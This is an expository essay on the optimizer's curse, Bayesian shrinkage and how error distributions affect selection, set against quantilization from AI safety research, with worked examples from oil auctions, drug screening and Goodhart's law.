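# The optimizer's curse and Bayesian shrinkage as an alternative to quantilization

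## An imperfect score and the disappointment it causes

When someone picks an option because it has the highest estimated value, its true value will on average fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This statistical effect is called the optimizer's curse. It affects managers who rank investments by projected return, grant-makers who rank charities, and computer programs that search for the plan with the best score.

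Decision analysts address this disappointment by correcting the score. They treat each estimate as noisy evidence, pull it toward what they would have expected beforehand, and choose the option with the best corrected estimate. This adjustment is called shrinkage, and it is larger when the estimate is less reliable. Quantilization, a proposal from AI safety research, instead limits how hard the agent selects on the uncorrected score. The agent draws at random from the better-scoring part of a range of actions that people already trust.

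### The choice problem

An agent must choose one action from a set. Each action a has a true value V(a), which measures what the designer or decision maker wants, but the agent cannot observe this value when it chooses. It can instead compute a proxy score, U(a). The error, E(a) = U(a) − V(a), is the amount by which the score overstates the true value. If a company scores a drilling project at $50 million and the project is worth $30 million, the error is $20 million.

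An error model is a joint probability distribution over the true values and the errors, including how the errors vary between actions. The agent can use it to turn an action's score into a posterior mean, which is the action's expected true value given that score. A base distribution D is a distribution over actions that the designer trusts to be acceptable on average, such as the actions human demonstrators would take in the agent's place. The designer may also be able to put an upper limit k on the expected hidden cost of an action drawn from D, where hidden cost is the amount by which U overstates the action's true value. This limit, called the average-cost bound, applies to D as a whole and doesn't specify which actions carry the cost.

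Three kinds of agent use these ingredients differently:

- A proxy maximizer takes the action with the highest U.
- A posterior maximizer takes the action with the highest posterior mean.
- A q-quantilizer draws an action at random from D restricted to the top fraction q by U, say the top tenth.

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper: “Quantilizers”*, compares a quantilizer to a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

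The posterior maximizer always picks the action with the highest posterior expected value, so it is deterministic except when actions tie. The quantilizer often picks an action that looks worse than another available one, because it draws from its top fraction without regard to which action there looks best. This is wasteful if the error model is right, but the quantilizer does not need an error model. It needs only D, plus k if anyone wants a guarantee. The choice between the two therefore depends on how much the designer knows about E. Posterior maximization requires knowing enough to work out what a given score is worth for a given action. A designer who knows only that the errors are tolerable on average over D can still use a quantilizer.

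### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the scores are unbiased, so that the error for every fixed action a averages to zero and 𝔼[U(a)] = V(a), where 𝔼 is the expectation over the errors with the true values held fixed. Let a* be the action with the highest score. Unbiasedness does not imply that 𝔼[U(a*)] = 𝔼[V(a*)], because the choice of a* depends on the errors, and an action with a large positive error is more likely to have the highest score.

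The proof takes two lines. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out as follows, in slightly different notation. Let b be the action that is truly best. Then

U(a*) − V(a*) ≥ U(a*) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b).

The left inequality holds because no action has a higher true value than b, and the right one holds because no action has a higher score than a*. The last term is the error in b's score, which averages zero because b was the best action before anyone computed a score. Taking expectations therefore gives 𝔼[U(a*)] ≥ 𝔼[V(a*)]. The difference between the two sides is the expected disappointment, which is zero only if the truly best action always gets the top score.

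The argument requires only that the estimates be unbiased and that the optimizer choose the action with the highest one. The errors can follow any distribution, differ in size from action to action, and depend on one another. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The paper also links the curse to the closely related problem of overfitting in machine learning, where a model chosen for its fit to one sample fits the next one less well.

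*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), the paper that named the phenomenon, starts with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest score is therefore the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution, which averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is still worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. For errors with a different standard deviation, it would be 85% of that standard deviation.

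The 0.85 comes from the way selection changes the distribution of scores. If a single score has the cumulative distribution F(x) and the density f(x), then the highest of n independent scores lies below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, and its density is n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹·f(x). The factor in front of f(x) reweights the original bell curve. With three options, this factor is below one for scores in roughly the lower 58% of the curve and rises toward three at the far right, so selection gives unlucky errors less weight and the luckiest ones nearly three times their original weight.

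The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. Smith and Winkler's table, which stops at ten, gives 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The same density gives 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000, so going from ten options to 1,000 only about doubles the disappointment. Growth is this slow because the errors are normally distributed. With heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often, the disappointment grows faster.

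Options of equal value are the worst case, because there is no real difference for the scores to pick up. Suppose instead that the three true values lie at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same unit errors as before. The original paper got the disappointment figures for this case wrong through a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, replaced them:

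| Gap Δ between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The correction more than doubles the expected disappointment at a gap of one standard deviation, which the paper had printed as 0.22. The old numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. On the corrected numbers, a chooser who finds the best option almost three times out of four still overestimates her pick by about half a standard deviation. She tends to overestimate even when she picks correctly, because the best option is more likely to rank first when its own error is positive.

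The expected disappointment is smaller when the errors in the scores are positively correlated. Smith and Winkler mention plans for developing an oil field that all rest on one estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but no plan gains an advantage over the others. They illustrate this with two options of equal value whose scores are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount d. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is too high by d/2 on average (0.75d − 0.25d). If the errors are perfectly correlated, both scores are too high half of the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. If they are perfectly negatively correlated, one score is always too high, the agent always picks that option, and the disappointment is the full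 d. The number of options alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of the curse. A thousand variations on a single plan, all scored with the same mistaken assumption, may produce less of a curse than ten plans scored separately, though all thousand scores could be badly wrong.

### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea came from the oil business. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why companies had earned so little on the Gulf of Mexico drilling leases they had won in sealed-bid auctions. They argued that the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overvalued the tract. Even if a company's estimates are right on average over all the tracts it bids on, they will be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, formally modeled this hypothesis and found that it held much more generally than the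 engineers had claimed.

Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) reports that in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Thaler notes that this does not prove anyone irrational. The later evidence on profits is mixed. One study of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, while another, with different assumptions about discount rates and oil prices, found that the firms made money. The second study still concluded that 12 of the 18 biggest bidders would have done better by scaling down all their bids.

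Thaler reports cleaner evidence from a classroom experiment. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Even when a group's estimates are too low on average, the winner can be someone whose estimate was too high.

In an auction, many bidders each have an estimate of the same object, whereas in the optimizer's curse a single decision maker has estimates of many objects. Two earlier works had described the optimizer's curse without naming it. Brown pointed out in 1974 that revenue forecasts for capital projects look overoptimistic in hindsight because firms do not adopt the projects with low forecasts. Harrison and March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a decision maker gets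 and what she expected, a term Smith and Winkler adopted. People kept finding the problem independently. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he co-wrote a paper with much the same content, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", published a year after Smith and Winkler's. By his count, it has been cited three times in twenty years.

### A forecast that is too high and a choice that is wrong

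Suppose somebody explains all this to a proxy maximizer. What should it do differently? Quite often nothing, except lower its expectations.

The curse concerns how well the chosen action's score forecasts that action's true value. This is easily confused with the separate question of whether the agent should have chosen another action. Here a choice counts as wrong if some other action had a higher expected true value, given everything the agent knew, regardless of how the chosen action turns out.

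When the errors are independent and of equal size, and the agent has the same prior (the same beliefs before seeing any score) about every action, one rule converts every score into a posterior mean. If the errors and the prior are also normal, a higher score always gives a higher posterior mean, so the correction doesn't change the ranking. The agent lowers its forecast for the top action, perhaps by a lot, but still chooses that action. In the table above, the chooser facing a gap of one standard deviation misses the best option 27% of the time. If she has no idea beforehand which option is which, no other rule applied to the same three scores would do better. She misses because she lacks information about the options, which correcting for the curse doesn't provide.

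The optimizer's curse is separate from the quality of the actions chosen. Suppose a device can compare any two actions and name the one that is probably better, but assigns no number to either. Its results can't fall short of its predictions on average, because it never predicts how good an action will be. An ordinary proxy maximizer whose scores produce the same ranking would take the same actions and get the same results, but it would be subject to the optimizer's curse.

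*Valuing Winners* (2026) draws the same line for randomized experiments, where an organization tests several treatments and rolls out the one with the best average result. The measured result of the winner is biased upward as a prediction. A decision maker who only wants to minimize regret, in the sense of the value lost by not picking the best treatment, has no use for the prediction, and the paper expects the plain uncorrected estimates to serve her well. (Some writers, Ben-Haim among them, use “regret” for the disappointment itself, which does not help.)

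A forecast that is too high can do damage when people use it for more than ranking options, such as to set a budget or to compare the winner with something whose value they know. If a sure payment of 0.5 is added to the earlier example of three options that are all worth zero, the top score will exceed 0.5 more often than not, and a proxy maximizer will then give up the payment for something worthless. In an oil auction, the bid corresponds to the sure payment, because the company pays a definite amount for a tract of uncertain value. Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse, one in which the winner loses money and a milder one in which it makes less than it expected. A company that bids well below its estimates can avoid the loss and still be disappointed.

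The sure payment is a special case, an option with no error beside options with large errors. Whenever errors differ in size, the ranking of the options can be wrong. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, made up an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box has a label that shows a count and the size of its noise. The first label reads 50 and has no noise. The other nine are very noisy, because somebody rolled two twenty-sided dice for each, subtracted one from the other and added the result to the true count. Their labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine of these boxes contain 45 coins, so a proxy maximizer, which takes the box marked 60, gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

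That agent suffers both harms. Its forecast was 15 coins too high, and its choice cost it 5 coins, because it got 45 when it could have had 50. If the exact box had contained 40 coins, the forecast would have been just as wrong, but the choice would have cost nothing.

The agent could have known better only if it had some idea of what such boxes usually contain. An agent that expects about 45 coins in a box will heavily discount a noisy estimate of 60 and leave an exact count of 50 alone. An agent that considers every number of coins equally likely has no reason to discount either figure and would take the 60. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values and choose by posterior means. This removes the expected disappointment and also corrects the ranking, provided the prior and the error sizes are right. Another commenter on the same post was “slightly unhappy” with the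 remedy because the choice of prior was not obvious. Ben-Haim also asks where one would get the probability distributions it requires, and goes on to a method that doesn't use them. A similar concern motivates quantilization.

Forecasts are calibrated when predicted values match average outcomes over many cases. The proxy maximizer's forecasts are not calibrated, because its scores are unbiased over all the actions it considers but too high on average over the actions it takes. Testing the scoring method only on a random sample of actions will not reveal this problem.

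### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

People who work on AI safety usually discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways this can happen into four kinds, which MIRI's *New paper: “Categorizing variants of Goodhart's Law”* (2018) summarizes in terms of a goal V and a proxy U. Three of them matter for the choice between a posterior maximizer and a quantilizer. The fourth, causal Goodhart, concerns interventions that break the link between proxy and goal. The standard example for all four is using height to find good basketball players.

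Regressional Goodhart is the failure that occurs when selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so a very high proxy value probably reflects a good deal of both. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player when MIRI wrote was 6'3", and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well.

Extremal Goodhart is the failure that occurs outside the range in which a proxy was reliable. Among ordinary people, for example, greater height goes with being better at basketball. That relationship no longer held for Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who reached 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

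In adversarial Goodhart, a proxy fails because someone exploits it. For example, if a scout recruits by reported height, aspiring players have a reason to lie about theirs.

The optimizer's curse is regressional Goodhart stated as a theorem. If the error averages zero for every fixed action, the error of the selected action is still positive on average. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this is not a kind of Goodhart at all. The objection has some merit if Goodhart's law is about a relationship between measure and goal that breaks down under optimization. With well-behaved errors, a higher score is still a reason to expect a higher true value, and maximizing the score may still be the best policy available. Whatever the label, a designer who faces only this kind of failure can often keep the maximizer and correct its forecasts.

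In the extremal case, the error no longer averages zero for each action. The score is systematically wrong in some region, and the agent goes there because the score is high. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model predicts outcomes from past data where treatments were assigned at random. Its average error on those data is as small as one likes, and the analysts also evaluate it on data they held back from fitting. Yet the treatment with the best prediction achieves nothing, although its predicted outcome is comparable to the best that any treatment could achieve. The paper calls the whole shortfall a winner's curse, which stretches the term well beyond selected noise. The average error over many treatments can be tiny while the error for one of them is enormous, and maximization selects that one. For the same reason, a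 bound on average cost under D does not protect a maximizer, because the bound applies to actions drawn at random from D and a maximizer picks the action with the highest score.

A posterior maximizer could cope with Wadlow if its error model included the fact that extreme height often comes from illness. Someone would have to build that fact in, or the agent would have to learn it from extreme cases, which are rare. Recruits who lie about their height are harder to handle, because the size of the error then depends on how the scout selects. A scout who measured a thousand people with no reason to lie would get an excellent model of the errors in reported height, but the model would be out of date as soon as recruits learned that he was selecting on reported height.

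## How shrinkage corrects an estimate, and when it changes the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to choose by posterior means. To compute an action's posterior mean, the agent needs its score, how valuable actions of this kind usually are, and how large the errors in their scores tend to be. The simplest model uses one normal distribution for the values and another for the errors.

### The normal model

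Before it sees a score, the agent believes that an action's true value V comes from a normal distribution N(μ, τ²). The mean μ is the value it expects, and the standard deviation τ describes how much actions of this kind really differ. The score U equals V plus an error, which is independent of V and comes from N(0, s²). Once the agent sees U, its expected value for the action is

𝔼[V | U] = μ + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (U − μ).

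The agent starts from μ, the value it would have expected without any score, and adds the fraction of the score's departure from μ, U − μ, that it accepts as real. That fraction is τ²/(τ² + s²), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true value (τ²) rather than from errors (s²). If the score is exact, s = 0 and the fraction is one, so the agent's estimate equals the score. As s grows, the fraction falls toward zero and the estimate moves back toward μ.

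The fraction is the slope of a regression line. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Here the covariance of V and U is τ², because the error is independent of V, and the variance of U is τ² + s². The same formula can be written as an average of the score and the prior mean, weighted by their precisions, 1/s² and 1/τ². Lindley and Smith (1972), in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, give this form for a group of estimates, using the group's average in place of μ when μ is not known beforehand.

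An unbiased score can still need correcting. Unbiasedness means that the scores for a given true value average out to that value. The agent has a score and wants the true value, and unbiasedness doesn't imply that the true values behind a given score average out to that score. Senn (2008), a statistician, compares the confusion to concluding that all Europeans are Greek because all Greeks are European. Smith and Winkler treat the issue as a matter of “proper conditioning”, since the agent knows the scores but not the true values when it chooses, and so should work with expectations given the scores.

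### Why a posterior maximizer expects no disappointment

Let m(a) be the posterior mean of action a given the scores of all the actions, and let a† be the action with the highest m. By the law of iterated expectations, an overall average equals the average of the conditional averages. Therefore

𝔼[V(a†) − m(a†)] = 𝔼[ 𝔼[V(a†) − m(a†) | all scores] ] = 𝔼[m(a†) − m(a†)] = 0.

The middle step works because the scores determine the choice. Once the agent has them, a† is one particular action and m(a†) is a known number, which is by definition the expected value of V(a†) given the scores. The step fails for a raw score, because a raw score isn't the expected true value given the scores. One commenter on Gelman's post *The optimizer’s curse* was confused for a long while because the curse seemed to violate this law, as it would if the scores were conditional expectations.

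Nothing in the proof requires normal distributions or independent errors. It doesn't even require the agent to take the best action. An agent that always took the action with the third-highest posterior mean would also get what it expected, on average. The reason to take the highest is a separate one, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, sets out. If a* is the action with the highest raw score, the same law gives

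𝔼[V(a†)] − 𝔼[V(a*)] = 𝔼[m(a†) − m(a*)] ≥ 0,

since no action has a higher posterior mean than a†. The posterior maximizer therefore does at least as well as the proxy maximizer, and better if the proxy maximizer sometimes takes an action with a lower posterior mean.

These expectations are averages under the agent's own model, taken over true values drawn from its prior and errors of the size it assumes. They may not hold for a particular set of true values. Suppose there are three options, with μ = 0 and τ = s = 1, so that the agent halves every score. If all three options are worth 0, the top score averages 0.85, and the agent expects about 0.42 but gets 0. If all three are worth 2, the top score averages 2.85, and the agent expects about 1.42 but gets 2. Averaged over the whole prior, the disappointments and pleasant surprises cancel. They need not cancel if the true values follow a different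 distribution from the prior.

When the prior is very wide, the fraction is close to one, so the posterior maximizer makes nearly the same choices and forecasts as the proxy maximizer. The blog post presents it as a puzzle that only the posterior maximizer is free of the curse. Under such a prior, the true values lie so far apart that errors rarely decide which option wins, so the proxy maximizer's expected disappointment is small too. When all options share one prior and one error size, that disappointment is c × s²/√(τ² + s²), where c is the figure for options of equal value (0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten). It equals c × s when τ is zero and approaches zero as τ grows. If the agent adopts a wide prior out of ignorance while the true values lie close together, some of the curse survives the correction. According to the post, this is the usual situation.

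### When the ranking changes

Suppose the agent's prior for each of three options is N(0, 1), and the scores differ in reliability:

| Option | Score | Standard deviation of the error | Fraction accepted | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| B | 2.2 | 0.5 | 4/5 | 1.76 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 1/17 | 0.47 |

A proxy maximizer takes C and expects 8, while a posterior maximizer takes B and expects 1.76. The posterior maximizer would expect the proxy maximizer to be disappointed by about 7.5 and to get about 1.3 less value than B would have given. C would need a score of about 30 to match B's expected value. C's score is high only in comparison with the other two scores. Under this prior, scores with an error as large as C's have a standard deviation of about 4.1, so 8 is roughly two standard deviations above what the agent expected. The scores of A and B are also about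 two standard deviations above expectation on their own scales.

Shrinkage can change the order of the options only if they differ in the shrinkage fraction or the prior mean. A difference in prior mean can be enough. Suppose the fraction is one half for two projects, but projects like the first are usually worth 0 and projects like the second are usually worth 2. If they score 3 and 2.5, their posterior means are 1.5 and 2.25, so the second project now ranks higher.

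In the previous section's example of boxes of gold coins, two agents who agree on the labels, the noise and the average box can make opposite choices if they disagree about τ, the standard deviation of the true counts. One box has an exact label of 50, and the other has a label of 60 with dice noise, whose standard deviation is about 8.2. Both agents treat the noise as roughly normal and expect 45 coins in a box. An agent that thinks τ is 5 values the box marked 60 at about 49 coins and takes the box with the exact label. An agent that thinks τ is 10 values the box marked 60 at about 54 coins and takes that one. The choice switches when τ is about 5.8.

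Shrinkage penalizes uncertainty only when the scores lie above the prior mean, though people sometimes take it for a general penalty. If the three options in the table score −3, −2.2 and −8, their posterior means are −1.50, −1.76 and −0.47, and the posterior maximizer takes C, the option with the worst score and the most noise. C's score is so noisy that the agent still estimates C to be nearly average, while it has good evidence that B is poor.

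### Scores that reveal their own unreliability

In these examples the agent knows how reliable each score is, but often it has to guess, and the score itself may be its best clue. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) studies this problem for people and firms, where noise and self-reinforcing success weaken the link between ability and results. It shows that extreme performance can be weak evidence of ability, so the top performers may not have the highest expected ability.

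A higher score can mean a lower expected value even when every option has the same prior and the agent applies the same rule to all of them. Suppose the prior is still N(0, 1), and that nine options in ten have scores with an error standard deviation of 0.5, while the tenth has one of 4. The agent can't tell which options are which. A score of 2 most likely comes from a reliable evaluation, and its posterior mean is 1.43. The posterior mean peaks at about 1.57 for a score of 2.5. Beyond that, the agent has to suspect a noisy evaluation, because a reliable one would hardly ever produce such a high score. The posterior mean falls to 1.38 at a score of 3, 0.48 at a score of 4 and 0.31 at a score of 5. It is no longer a linear function of the score because the errors, taken together, are no longer normal.

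Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, in *When More Selection is Worse*, find a related effect in repeated selection. In their model, each period's performance is skill plus noise, and skill is unrelated to risk-taking. As selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall.

### Errors that options share

Errors in the scores of different options can have a common source. For example, every strategy for developing an oil field may be scored using the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. When errors are shared like this, the agent can't correct each score separately, because each score is also evidence about the error in the others.

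In the normal model, the posterior means are then μ + T(T + S)⁻¹(U − μ), where U and μ are the vectors of scores and prior means, T is the covariance matrix of the true values, and S is the covariance matrix of the errors. For one option, this reduces to the formula above.

Suppose that five strategies score 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4. Each strategy's true value has a N(0, 1) prior, each score has its own error with a standard deviation of 1, and all five scores share a further error with a standard deviation of 3. True value alone is extremely unlikely to produce five scores averaging 5, so the agent estimates the shared error at about 4.8. It subtracts this from every score and halves the remainder. The top strategy's estimate is then 0.61. It would be 3 if the scores had only independent errors.

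The ranking within the group hasn't changed, because the shared error cancels when comparing two strategies that both contain it. But an unrelated project with a score of 2 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 has a posterior mean of 1, so the agent should prefer it to a strategy in the group that scored 6. When only some of the options share an error, the correction moves them up or down together, which can change which option comes first.

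The calculation assumed that the true values of the strategies were independent. High scores across a whole group might instead mean that the group is good. The agent can't tell shared merit from shared error by looking at the scores, so its prior has to specify how likely each is. Statisticians have long argued over the same question about the prior.

### Does having picked the winner call for a further correction?

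In classical statistics, anyone who decides what to estimate after looking at the data must adjust for that decision. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that Bayesians don't need to, because a posterior distribution is “already fully conditioned on the data”. Once an agent has all the scores, being told which is highest adds no information. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes this as the predominant Bayesian view until recent years. Dawid saw nothing illogical in it but thought many people would find it hard to accept. With independent options and a known prior, the shrinkage formula doesn't include the number of options, so a score of 3 with an error standard deviation of 1 becomes 1.5 whether it beat two other options or two thousand.

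Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested this with a simulation of drug screening. Each run had ten compounds with true effects drawn from N(0, 1) and measurements with an error variance of 4, so the formula shrinks each measurement to a fifth of its value. In 500 runs he picked a compound at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measurement. He then fitted a line predicting true effect from measured effect in each group. The slopes were 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measurements and higher true effects, but a given measurement predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

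This seems much less strange if one looks at the amount of the correction instead of the fraction. With τ = s = 1, the agent always halves the score. The highest of ten scores averages about 2.2, so the agent subtracts about 1.1. The highest of a thousand averages about 4.6, so it subtracts about 2.3. Having more options raises the expected winning score and therefore the correction, by exactly enough to keep the expected disappointment at zero.

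It is still strange how much the agent must already know. Senn (2013) observes in a later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, that having such a prior is like having seen the true values of a vast number of treatments. Nine more noisy measurements add very little to that, so the agent rightly ignores them when it judges the tenth. This holds even for a prior that seems vague because its variance is large. Dawid called this "an unreasonable determinism property".

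Senn's alternative is a hierarchical prior, one with two levels. Chemists who find a promising compound tend to test others with a similar structure, so he supposes that the compounds in a class have true effects scattered around a class average, which is itself unknown. The prior variance of any single compound is still 1. A share γ² of it comes from differences between compounds within the class, and the rest comes from differences between classes. Now the other measurements matter, since they carry information about the class. Take an error variance of 1/2, a winning measurement of 3, and an average of 1 for the others. Senn's formula then gives these posterior means for the winner:

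| Share of the variance within the class (γ²) | 2 compounds tested | 5 compounds | 100 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the top row, all compounds in a class are equally good, so the winner's lead is pure noise, and a hundred measurements pull its forecast down almost to the average of its rivals. In the bottom row, class tells the agent nothing about a compound, so the prior is the same as the one-level prior. In the row for 0.75, surprisingly, the winner's forecast rises, because the rivals' average of 1 is better than the prior mean of 0 and so suggests a good class. Testing more rivals can therefore lower the forecast, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on a number that makes no difference when the agent has only one compound to judge.

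Even with two levels, Senn's formula would treat a compound the same way if it had come third, given the same measurements, so the agent is not correcting for selection as such. Selection matters separately only when the agent has lost some of the data. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) compares the expected value given only the winner's score with the expected value given that score and the fact that it won. These can differ, as they do in Senn's simulation of the two-level case, where the lines for winners and random compounds separate. Somebody who hears only the best score should therefore ask how many scores there were, which is unnecessary for somebody who has them all.

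Senn gives a case in which every Bayesian must adjust for selection. A researcher takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten lots of 20, and reports the lot with the highest average. The reported figure is therefore the highest of ten estimates of the same true value. An agent would be in this position if it ran a noisy evaluation of one plan ten times and kept the best result as the plan's score. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) reports the same distinction from work by Mandel and Rinott, who found that selection changes the inference when all the experiments share one true value, but not when each experiment has a newly drawn one.

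Dawid's logic seems to be right. An agent that has computed a posterior mean from all the scores and a sound prior should not adjust it further, and a second deduction for having picked the winner would make its forecasts too low on average. But a sound prior is hard to get, and selection makes errors in the prior do more harm. In a remark that the blog's host posted under Senn's 2013 piece, Dawid wrote that when people select by some kind of optimization, the sensitivity to the prior “can be enormously inflated”, and that a convenient textbook prior may then lead to conclusions nobody should believe. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, raise the same worry about online experiments at Meta, and give each experiment its own shrinkage factor so that less depends on one choice of prior. Lockhart (2019), in *Bayes factors with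 (overly) informative priors*, warns against priors that make a large number of unknowns independent, because such priors make it hard to learn from data. An agent with such a prior could see 999 poor scores in a category without lowering its estimate of the thousandth option.

### How the remedy reached writers on AI

People who write about AI learned of the decision analysts' remedy partly from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a September 2011 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, who later directed MIRI. The essay quotes Smith and Winkler's instructions at length and takes its picture of the curse from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook. Later posts on AI alignment link to it, including *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, both from 2019.

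In Muehlhauser's example, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, receives a complex analysis that gives work on existential risk from AI astronomical expected value, and he is skeptical. Muehlhauser concludes that some skepticism is justified and that Karnofsky should combine the analysis with an appropriate prior. One commenter objected that this only produces new estimates with the same problem. The no-disappointment proof answers that objection if the model is right, because the maximum of a set of posterior means needs no further discount. Another commenter noticed that the essay's illustration gave every option the same error size, whereas Karnofsky had to compare moderate, fairly certain estimates with huge, very uncertain ones.

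Under the normal formula, a larger estimate can make an option less attractive if its uncertainty grows with it. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1) and the error in an estimate is typically as large as the estimate, so s = U. The posterior mean is then U/(1 + U²). An estimate of 1 is worth 0.5, an estimate of 10 is worth about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 is worth about 0.001, so above 1, a larger estimate lowers the posterior mean. Someone who believes in rare but enormous opportunities can fairly object that this result follows from the choice of prior, since N(0, 1) assigns almost no probability to a true value near 1,000.

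## How the tails of the error decide whether high scores mean anything

When true values are normally distributed and all errors come from one normal distribution, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. This did not hold in the previous section, where some evaluations were reliable and others noisy. Whether it holds for other kinds of error depends mostly on how common very large errors are compared with very large true values.

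### From two densities to a curve

Suppose every action has the same prior density f_V for its true value and the same density f_E for its error, and the two are independent. A score of u can come from any true value v, as long as the error makes up the difference, u − v. Bayes' rule weights each v by how common it is, multiplied by how common the required error is:

𝔼[V | U = u] = ∫ v f_V(v) f_E(u − v) dv / ∫ f_V(v) f_E(u − v) dv.

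A posterior maximizer uses this function of u to turn scores into values. When both densities are normal, its graph is the straight line from the previous section.

The shape of the curve of expected true value against score depends, at high scores, on how quickly large errors become rarer. If true value has a N(0, 1) prior and the error is normal, the error density falls ever more steeply as errors get larger, so a very high score is more likely to come from a good action with a lucky error than from luck alone. Each further point of score is evidence of both more value and more luck, so expected true value keeps rising with the score.

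Laplace errors have a density made of two exponential curves back to back, so they become rarer by the same factor with each additional point. For true values below u, f_E(u − v) is proportional to e^(−u/b) × e^(v/b), where b is the scale of the errors. The first factor is the same for every v and cancels out of the ratio, so once the score is high, raising it further gives the agent no new information. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the curve levels off at √2, or about 1.41.

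With power-law errors, whose density falls like x^(−β), an error of 1,000 is almost as common as an error of 998. A score of 1,000 therefore hardly distinguishes an action worth 0 from one worth 2. As scores grow, the posterior returns to the prior, so the action's expected value falls back to the prior mean.

One formula covers all three cases. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the error density and ℓ′ its slope. Differentiating the ratio above with respect to u gives

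d𝔼[V | U = u]/du = Cov(V, ℓ′(u − V) | U = u).

For normal errors, ℓ′(u − V) is (V − u)/s², which increases with V, so the covariance is positive. It equals the posterior variance of V divided by s², and with a normal prior this is the shrinkage fraction. For Laplace errors, ℓ has a constant slope on each side of zero, so the covariance vanishes at high scores. For power-law errors, ℓ bends upward in the tail, so the covariance is negative there. The curve can fall only if the log density of the errors bends upward somewhere.

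### Curves for other error distributions

In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a program for short research projects, computed such curves numerically. They used generalized normal distributions, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x/a|^β). The shape parameter β is 2 for a normal distribution and 1 for a Laplace distribution, and smaller values mean heavier tails. The team gave both the true values and the errors a standard deviation of 1 and varied β separately for each.

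The curve rose without limit unless the errors had β ≤ 1 and the true values had a larger β than the errors. Heavy-tailed errors alone did not limit it, because if true values are just as heavy-tailed, an extreme score is as likely to come from an extremely good action as from an extreme error. If the two distributions have the same β and the same standard deviation, the curve is exactly u/2 by symmetry.

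The team then let the size of the errors vary between actions. Each error was normal, and its standard deviation was drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of about 3.3. They tried a N(0, 1) prior and a uniform prior between −0.5 and 0.5. With both priors, the best scores to pick were fairly close to 0, and the curve fell toward the prior mean at very high scores.

This happens even though each error is normally distributed. An error of size x most likely comes from an action whose standard deviation is proportional to x^(2/3), so the density of the mixture falls roughly like exp(−c·x^(2/3)) for some constant c. This corresponds to β = 2/3, a heavier tail than exponential. The curve would not decline if the agent knew each action's standard deviation.

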